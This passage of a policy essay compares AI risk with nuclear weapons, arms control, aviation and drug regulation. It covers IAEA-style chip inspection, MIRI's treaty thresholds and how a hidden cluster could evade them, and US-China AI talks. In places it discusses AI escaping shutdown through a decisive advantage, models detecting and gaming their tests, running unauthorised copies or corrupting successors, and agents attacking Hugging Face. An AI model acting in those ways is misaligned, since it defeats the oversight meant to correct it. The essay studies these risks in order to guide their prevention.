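| Most nuclear wars would leave survivors | How bad a failure would be |
| People agree that the weapons kill, and leaders fear nuclear war | The will to be careful |

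Deterrence restrains a weapon's owner, because a government has cities and people to lose. A missile has no plans of its own, so nobody has to deter it. In 1962 and 1983 the weapons also could not fire until a person chose to fire them, which gave Arkhipov and Petrov a chance to hesitate. An AI system that pursued its own aims would remove that chance. This difference is already partly real, since nobody told the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to attack it.

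The distinction is not perfectly sharp for nuclear weapons either. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, mentions Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a counterattack if an enemy had killed the leadership. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to give the final order, but the Soviet Union had gone a long way towards letting a machine decide.

People could try to deter an AI system by threatening to shut it down. That might work if the system could not prevent the shutdown, but by definition it would fail against one with a decisive strategic advantage. Governments can still deter each other by threatening to retaliate if a rival uses AI as a weapon. So the nuclear precedent is somewhat reassuring about hostile states with AI, but very little about superintelligence acting on its own.

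Nielsen, a scientist and writer, gives the best evidence that the scarcity of nuclear weapons helped us survive them. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the journalist John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published this, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the uranium or plutonium is so hard to get. Nielsen thinks a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but one with thousands of rogue owners could not.

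AI also depends on a scarce ingredient. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced computer chips, and a government could try to control who gets them. But every bomb needs its own plutonium, so a thief who steals the design still has no weapon, whereas a model has to be trained only once. Anyone who has the file can then copy it and run it with far fewer chips. Controlling chips can therefore limit who builds a new system, but it is a poor way to limit who has an existing one.

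Krishnan writes that companies have trained models with more computing power than the level some people had treated as dangerous, including models that anyone can download, and that no disaster followed. He offers this as reassurance, which is the same argument as the one from nuclear survival, but based on a year or two instead of 81. His example is also some evidence that copies of a once-feared kind of AI can spread quickly.

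This difference matters even to someone who doubts that a machine would rebel. Nielsen thinks people who argue about rogue AI overlook a more general danger, that very capable AI would let many people discover and build terrible weapons. In his view, even AI that always obeyed its owners would be dangerous, because so many people would own it.

Nuclear arsenals grew fast. The United States went from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, roughly a sixtyfold increase, or about 50 percent a year. At tenfold a year, the figure in the list, a stockpile would grow ten billion times larger in a decade. The comparison is loose, because more computing power does not make a model more dangerous in the way that more warheads make an arsenal bigger. But if AI ability does grow much faster than governments can respond, they will not have the several decades they had in the nuclear case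 to work out hotlines, launch procedures and rules for crises.

Nielsen worries that dealing with problems as they appear works only while dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He cites another expert who failed to foresee a breakthrough, Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, whereas AI could cause extinction. But the prospect of survivors did not help prevent nuclear war, so any mechanism that did would have worked just as well if the war had been deadlier. The difference does affect how much reassurance people need. A yearly risk of 1 percent is alarming if the result is a ruined civilisation that might recover, and worse if the result is extinction.

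The contrast also assumes that an AI disaster would be sudden and complete. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, argues that AI is less like a nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climate and food failures that might follow a war. The comparison refers to the way AI spreads false information and deepens political division. The paper warns that comparing AI with sudden annihilation could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

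### Castle Bravo

According to the list, engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon will be before they build it. This claim can be tested against history.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 megatons. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the more common one, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that burned as additional fuel.

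Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One of the 23 crewmen died that September. The designers could also overestimate a bomb's yield. About five weeks after Bravo, they expected a test called Castle Koon to yield about a megaton, but it produced roughly a tenth of that.

So the claim is fair for a design that engineers have tested many times, but too strong for a new one. An error of two and a half times might still count as "roughly", but it was large enough to hurt people whom the planners had thought safe. Bravo doesn't contradict the other half of the claim, that engineers know how much nuclear material will start a chain reaction, because the mistake was about fuel in a later stage of the explosion.

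Pessimists about AI can also cite the Bravo test. Physicists understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model, and they still missed a reaction in the main ingredient of their fuel. If a new device can surprise its designers when the science is good, it is reasonable to expect worse surprises when the science is poor. This argument strengthens the case for caution about both technologies, but it relies on a resemblance between them and so weakens the claim that AI is different from nuclear weapons.

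Accurate predictions of yield may also have done little to prevent nuclear war. A government that holds back because its enemy can destroy its cities doesn't care much whether a warhead yields 6 megatons or 15. Calculation was more useful before the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists worked out that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate, before training a much more capable model, that it won't turn against people, so in that respect the difference in understanding is serious.

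### Whether people agree about the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone accepts that nuclear weapons kill, that physicists are not split into camps with strange attitudes toward them, and that leaders work hard to avoid a war that could kill their own families. They say none of this is true of AI.

These arguments describe a consensus about nuclear weapons that did not exist at first. Krishnan recounts that von Neumann was so sure the Soviet Union would attack once it had the bomb that he called for bombing Moscow first. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. The horror that now surrounds these weapons grew over years. Castle Bravo contributed to it, because the fate of the fishing crew caused mass protests in Japan and helped build the movement against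 nuclear testing. People did not need to agree about nuclear weapons from the start to avoid a nuclear war.

Opinion about AI has also shifted, including Gates's. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He now thinks that comparisons with past technological revolutions don't hold, because earlier changes took generations and created new jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI can replace that thought. He did not withdraw his claim about nuclear survival, and he still draws on that history in proposing an international body with some features of nuclear inspections.

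Gates told Axios that he did not really know anybody who was not concerned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called him the latest in a string of prominent technologists to warn of AI's risks. But he worries about much besides extinction, and such broad concern is not the agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. TechCentral.ie (2026) expected many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration to push back.

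Experts are also still split. Several Anthropic employees said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, and the computer scientist Cal Newport replied that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* still treats the companies as potentially harmful. Physicists in 1954, by contrast, were not arguing about whether hydrogen bombs could exist.

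Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about the present, though less so than when their book appeared in 2025. People could remove this difference more easily than the others, so it is not a permanent reason to set the nuclear precedent aside. The history of nuclear opinion suggests that a frightening accident can change minds, if people survive it.

### Luck and novelty are separate objections

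People who reject the nuclear precedent often go straight to the ways in which AI is new, but the arithmetic and the near misses are enough to show that the precedent is weak. Even if AI were exactly like a nuclear weapon, 81 years without nuclear war would be weak evidence of good management, because a world with a worrying amount of risk would often have produced the same record.

The argument from novelty is separate, and it would matter even if the nuclear record were much better. Suppose historians could show that the yearly risk had always been below 0.1 percent because plutonium was scarce. We would have an excellent reason to trust scarcity, but we would still have to ask whether it works on AI, which people can copy.

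The two objections are in slight tension. AI's differences from nuclear weapons weaken the precedent only to the extent that good management, rather than luck, kept the nuclear peace. If it was all luck, the list of ten differences is irrelevant. A pessimist who stresses both objections is therefore claiming that the peace depended partly on luck and partly on things AI will lack. That position is coherent, but the pessimist has to explain what those things were, just as the optimist does.

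Only a set of mechanisms remains of the precedent, and an optimist can ask whether AI could have an equivalent of each. Petrov's hesitation suggests keeping a person with the time and authority to refuse between an AI system and anything irreversible, which is possible as long as the system cannot get around that person. Scarcity suggests controlling chips, though finished models can spread. Gates named a different mechanism, the nonproliferation regime, which depended on inspectors being able to find and count what they were trying to control.

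## Arms control treaties as a model for AI

Governments that feared each other have still agreed to limit their most dangerous weapons, and people who take comfort from this expect them to do the same with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other, so Washington and Beijing presumably don't have to be friends to reach an agreement. Inspections also meant that neither side had to take the other's word for everything.

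### What the treaties achieved

The first big attempt at nuclear arms control failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should control every dangerous part of the atomic industry. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

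The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) went much better. In 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The NPT came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine countries have the bomb today. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the NPT has 191 parties, but that India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without joining, and that North Korea is a former member.

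The treaty probably doesn't deserve all the credit. Kennedy was describing what he feared would happen if nobody acted, not making a careful forecast. Countries such as West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection instead of building their own weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

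Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But a government can still lie in its declaration. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared chemicals, but international investigators held it responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in 2017.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The world has roughly 12,000 warheads, compared with about 70,000 in 1986. Arms control treaties contributed to that fall, but they lasted only as long as both governments wanted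 them.

Agreements with inspectors have a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, but that doesn't prove inspection is the reason. Governments may accept inspectors mainly for weapons they can do without, and by the 1990s many armies considered poison gas more trouble than it was worth.

### Why AI might be harder to control

Some people who fear AI think this history offers little help. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued that AI could have catastrophic consequences but differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for treaties. Governments developed the bomb, whereas private companies are developing AI. Inspectors can count bombs and the plants that make them, but the main advances in AI happen in people's heads. In their view, AI is also moving too quickly for long negotiations. They did not reject arms control altogether,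 however, and wanted Washington and Beijing to start talking.

The objection about commerce is the weakest of these, because chemical companies are commercial too, and inspectors visit their plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But AI companies have far more reason to resist a treaty, because it would restrict the systems they sell, whereas chemical companies never made much money from nerve gas. The objections about counting and speed depend on how inspection works.

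### How inspectors keep track of plutonium

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, unusual plants. Governments that accept inspection declare their plants and stocks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks whether the opening stock plus deliveries, minus whatever has left, matches the amount now present. Inspectors measure samples, and they seal containers and install cameras to detect any movement of material between visits.

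The IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it needs to notice a loss. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect a loss within about a month for unirradiated material that could quickly be turned into a bomb, and within about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. These deadlines are meant to give other governments enough time to react before a bomb exists.

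Even this system has gaps. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the total only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, which is one reason for the seals and cameras. Iraq exposed a worse problem by running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA did not write a new protocol giving inspectors wider access until after the 1991 Gulf War revealed the programme.

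### What inspectors could count in AI

AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium is the specialised computer chip, which very few companies can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely on this in their treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their proposal, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and monitors would track new ones from the factory.

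| Nuclear inspection | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments declare their plants | Governments declare data centres above a certain size | Small sites may be able to train a model together |
| Inspectors keep accounts of plutonium | Inspectors keep a register of chips | Companies have already sold many chips that nobody tracks |
| 8 kilograms is enough for one bomb | A limit on the computing used to train a model | Nobody knows how much is dangerous |
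| Inspectors notice a loss within about a month | Inspectors notice forbidden training | A large hidden cluster might finish in days |
| Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts | None for a finished model | Copying a file leaves the original in place |

Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban's limit is tight, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to be in a monitored facility.

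These numbers are fairly consistent, since sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which would cost around $30 million, could reach it in about 12 days. It would use roughly a megawatt of electricity, as plenty of ordinary factories do, so power use is a poor way to find it, though a good way to find the giant data centres behind leading models.

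Many existing models have already crossed the limit, so crossing it is not like completing a bomb. If the danger starts only at 100 times the limit, the hidden cluster would need more than three years to reach it, which gives inspectors a much better chance of finding the cluster. The two thresholds are hard to compare because the IAEA's 8 kilograms comes from physics, while the 10²⁴ limit is a cautious guess.

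The guess also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only 10²² a little over four years later, and they propose no monitoring below 10²². Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

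For this reason they would restrict not just large training runs but also research into better training methods, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors can't count ideas, so they would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training uses only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet biological programme employed about that many people and stayed largely secret for some fifteen years. The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It's online companion would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, which seems a sensible lesson from Pasechnik's defection.

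Inspectors would also have to know what each chip is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. The draft suggests cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this could be very costly where AI supports important services, and that improvements in training across scattered sites could make exemptions for small clusters unsafe. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

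Finished models have no nuclear equivalent. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe exists, controls would have to be much more intrusive and cover its use as well as its training. The chip method therefore works only if governments adopt it before anyone trains such a model.

### The book's proposal and MIRI's treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Critics often shorten this to a ban on owning more than eight chips. The draft treaty in the book's companion raises the number to 16 and describes its figures as guesses that need more study.

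In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies "can't be implemented and would tank the global economy if they were." Scher and colleagues think people could keep using existing AI, since the limits apply mainly to large new training runs. They accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would lose its lead.

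The two drafts handle the veto, the problem Baruch faced, differently. The companion's draft sets up an agency whose 15-member council would approve surprise inspections by majority vote. In MIRI's later version, the United States and China would be the only initial council members and would have to agree on every new measure. Their council would also approve surprise inspections, so either government could apparently block one on its own territory. The later version looks easier to sign but harder to enforce, though each government would also use its own satellites and spies to check compliance.

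Under both drafts, governments would start with pressure such as sanctions if someone tried to build a superintelligence. The companion's draft also permits sabotage and military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

### Whether pessimists can rely on this precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares list ten ways in which nuclear weapons are easier to manage than superintelligence, then propose a treaty modelled on nuclear arms treaties. They seem to accept or reject precedents depending on whether they like the conclusion.

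Scher and colleagues have a reasonable defence for citing arms control treaties. Arguing that governments *could* stop AI development requires only examples of governments doing something similar, whereas arguing that "we controlled nuclear weapons, so we'll probably control AI" requires treaties to work most of the time. Scher and colleagues say that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective." They also identify what made nuclear inspection work, a scarce physical ingredient, and argue that AI has one too, which is the right way to defend the comparison.

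A bigger problem is that the NPT's record falls short of their own standard. The NPT is one of the most successful arms control treaties, yet four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it. If any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, a treaty with the same record would fail completely. Scher and colleagues recognise this and draft a stronger commitment, which requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence anywhere, including in countries that never signed.

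Arms control offers far fewer examples of enforcement than of inspection. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but nobody has used force to make the United States, Russia or China obey an arms control treaty. MIRI argues that a coalition could succeed without every country if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for most countries, which depend on imported chips, but it doesn't solve the problem of a superpower that decides to leave, as Russia largely did with New START.

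The argument that we have only one chance also applies to AI treaties, but not strictly. IAEA inspectors could learn from Iraq's nuclear programme because it had not yet produced a bomb. If inspectors caught a company secretly training a medium-sized model, they could likewise improve their methods before anyone built something deadly. So an AI treaty could improve through trial and error, provided the early violations were small.

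The best reason to doubt the precedent is still that AI may change faster than governments can negotiate. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to look for clusters about 20,000 times smaller after nine years of talks than at the start. Governments sometimes move faster. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, but their governments had been discussing a ban for years. Governments could perhaps finish an AI treaty that quickly if they did most of the technical work beforehand.

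### MacAskill's objection to a halt

MacAskill, who thinks an AI takeover is much less likely than Yudkowsky does, called a global halt "extremely unlikely to happen" in his review of the book. He also thinks a halt could do harm if governments carried it out badly. If only the leading companies stopped, weaker competitors could catch up, leaving more companies in the race when it resumed. He also worries that demanding a halt distracts people from more practical measures. He describes failing to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, because that person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, which they considered a stupid idea.

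Some readers took the review as a rejection of government control in general. MacAskill replied that he supports monitoring computing power and wants society to have more options for slowing down. He rejects the claim that only a worldwide halt would make a real difference.

Scher and colleagues agree with part of this. They say the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They therefore propose starting with modest steps to build confidence. That makes a halt less all-or-nothing, although campaigners could still end up with the partial version that MacAskill fears.

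The Biological Weapons Convention is a good precedent for MacAskill's worry about a badly executed halt. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union built up its own under a treaty that provided no way to check compliance. This precedent counts most heavily against a halt without inspections, which are the part of MIRI's plan that a compromise would probably weaken.

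### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement uses "AI", but the commitments are nearly the same.

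Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, which he called "very important" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had scheduled the next dialogue for November 27.

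The closest historical parallel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline limits no weapons, but it can keep an accident from turning into a war. The two governments did not sign a treaty limiting long-range missiles until 1972. The AI dialogue likewise includes no training limits, chip register or inspections. It could become the first stage of MIRI's plan, but Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

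Competition over chips may make the later stages harder. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent, who thinks China is many years behind, said it was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. If China catches up, the United States will lose much of its power to decide who gets advanced chips, and an accurate count will depend on China opening its factories to inspectors.

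## How aviation and medicines became safer, and whether AI can follow

Airlines and drug companies became much safer without any treaty between rivals. National regulators oversaw most of the improvement, and both industries kept growing and making money. Someone who doubts that Washington and Beijing will ever sign an AI treaty can therefore treat aviation and medicine as more practical models. Airlines became safer mainly by learning from crashes, whereas governments made drug companies test their products on small groups before selling them to everyone.

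### How a crash leads to a rule

Jet airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025). Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate was 60 percent lower in the last ten years than in the ten years before. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 8 fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025.

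Deaths vary much more from year to year than the fatal accident rate does, because one crash can account for most of them. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing figures from ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, reports that the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. An Air India crash at Ahmedabad caused 260 of the 2025 deaths. Boeing's summary leaves out that crash because ICAO's experts had not yet agreed on a category for it, so even in aviation the safety record depends on what people decide to count.

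Better aircraft explain part of the long decline in crash rates. By Boeing's count, early jets that no longer fly, such as the Comet and the Boeing 707, had 3.04 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the 737s that entered service in the late 1990s. But the designers of the newer aircraft knew why many of the older ones had crashed.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles away. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet, while the controller expected them to stay above the high ground on their chart. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

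The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, blamed unclear procedures as well as the crew's decision to descend. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, rewrote the procedures to require pilots to stay at their last assigned altitude until they reached a published part of the route. Within a month of the crash it had also ordered airlines to fit large jets with a device that warns the crew when the plane is too close to the ground.

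The device measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about twelve seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. The FAA later required a better version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map.

Investigators of the TWA crash also found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. In 1975 the FAA set up a national scheme for reporting near misses. A year later it handed the scheme to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's confidential scheme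 as an example from another industry, and notes that limited immunity from punishment encourages people in aviation to report.

The NTSB investigates crashes, publishes its evidence and recommends changes, but the FAA decides what to require. Congress made the board fully independent of the transport department in 1975, so that nobody investigating a crash would answer to the officials who had approved the aircraft or the procedure.

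Regulators don't always ground an aircraft type after its first crash. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the type might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Five months later another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the total deaths to 346. Within days, regulators around the world grounded the type. This made sense because every MAX had the same faulty software.

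The aviation industry learned these lessons through deadly accidents. By Boeing's count, commercial jets have made 998 million departures since 1959 and had 645 fatal accidents, which killed 31,716 people, or about 49 per accident.

### Testing medicines before people can buy them

In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that doctors already prescribed as tablets and powder. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required toxicity tests, so the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which legally implied that it contained alcohol. The FDA recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

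The next year, Congress passed a law that required companies to show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. But a company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, did not know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the evidence for its safety was too thin. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the FDA's 60-day deadline. By the time the drug's German maker withdrew it in West Germany in late 1961, it had harmed about 10,000 babies around the world. The United States had 17 known cases, from samples the American company had given to doctors.

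A 1962 law required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. It also ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug. Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases before applying for approval. The FDA gives these rough figures.

| Phase | People | Length | Drugs that go on to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
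| 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | About 33% |
| 3: does it work, and what are the side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares suggests that only about 6 percent of drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275).

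Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug kills one patient in 5,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 55 percent chance of including no such death. A trial may also be too short to reveal slow harms. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators therefore also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, which partly resembles aviation's method.

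Trials can go wrong too. In London in 2006, doctors gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers within about an hour. All six went into organ failure but survived. European regulators then advised researchers to give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next.

### Which conditions AI meets

People learned to make aircraft and medicines safer under particular conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

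| Condition | Why it matters | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable units | A fault in one shows what to fix in the rest | Met: companies run thousands of identical copies of a model |
| Bounded accidents | People must survive to investigate and make repairs | Met so far, but pessimists expect this to change |
| Failures that come to light | Nobody can investigate an unnoticed fault | Partly met |
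| Stable products | A test or a repair must still apply later | Mostly unmet: companies replace models within months |
| Test subjects that don't react strategically | Behaviour in a trial must predict behaviour in use | Increasingly doubtful |
| An independent authority | Companies have reasons to hide or play down faults | Partly met: most outside evaluators work by invitation |

AI has some advantages here. Airlines can take years to fit a new part to every aircraft, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace every copy in a day. Testers can also run a model thousands of times in an afternoon, which is far cheaper than recruiting 3,000 patients. These advantages shrink once a company lets people download a model, because nobody can recall the copies the way the FDA's inspectors recalled the elixir.

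The sulfanilamide case shows why stability matters. Doctors had good evidence about the drug, but it didn't apply to the new liquid version because the solvent was poisonous. AI developers also change their products after testing them, by retraining a model or giving it new tools. A model that was harmless when it could only write text may be dangerous once it can send emails and run programs.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether governments could approve advanced AI models as they approve drugs. They think simply copying drug approval would work badly for AI. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and the harms could spread from one user to others. They don't reject approval altogether, since regulators could learn from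 other AI rules and from better tests. The FDA gained its powers in stages and after failures, so the problems with approving AI in 2024 don't show that approval will always suit it badly.

### The case for setting these precedents aside

Pessimists can accept that aviation and medicines became safer and still deny that this bears on superintelligence. Aviation became safe over 645 fatal accidents, and after each one nearly everyone in the world was still alive to learn from it. They argue that nobody would survive a failure on the first critical try, meaning the first attempt to control an AI capable of killing everyone. Medicine looks like a more promising precedent because trials take place before a drug goes on sale, but trials rely on the drug acting the same way afterwards. A capable AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

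Patients react to being in a trial. People who think they have taken a painkiller often feel better even if it was a dummy pill, so researchers hide which patients got the real drug. Developers try something similar when they disguise a test as ordinary work. But a patient in a blinded trial usually has no way to find out which pill she took, and no reason to mislead the researchers. Disguising tests works only as long as the model can't detect them.

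A further difference is that AI systems can do harm before a company releases them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Long before release, a misaligned model might also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. The early phases of a drug trial are fairly safe for the public because only the volunteers take the drug, whereas the test in the Hugging Face case harmed an outside company.

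These are good objections to relying on trials for a system that can plan around its testers, but much weaker objections to using aviation's methods on the harms that AI does now. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was serious, but people contained it, investigated it and learned how the agents had done it. Many AI harms are also repeatable. A model that deletes a customer's files or gives dangerous medical advice will do it again elsewhere, because all of its copies share the fault. Investigators can run the model many times in similar conditions until they find the cause, whereas air crash investigators usually have to work from wreckage.

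Some people add that AI companies already run something like phased trials. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with a small version, so that it could look for misuse before releasing the full one. Other companies now often give a model to a few customers first. Like phased trials, these staged releases limit how many people a fault can reach, but they usually lack an outside body with the power to stop the next stage and a standard that the company fixed in advance. Since the TGN1412 trial, a doctor who gave an untested drug to hundreds of people at once would be breaking an accepted rule, but no comparable rule required OpenAI to start with a few agents in the July test.

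### Reporting AI incidents

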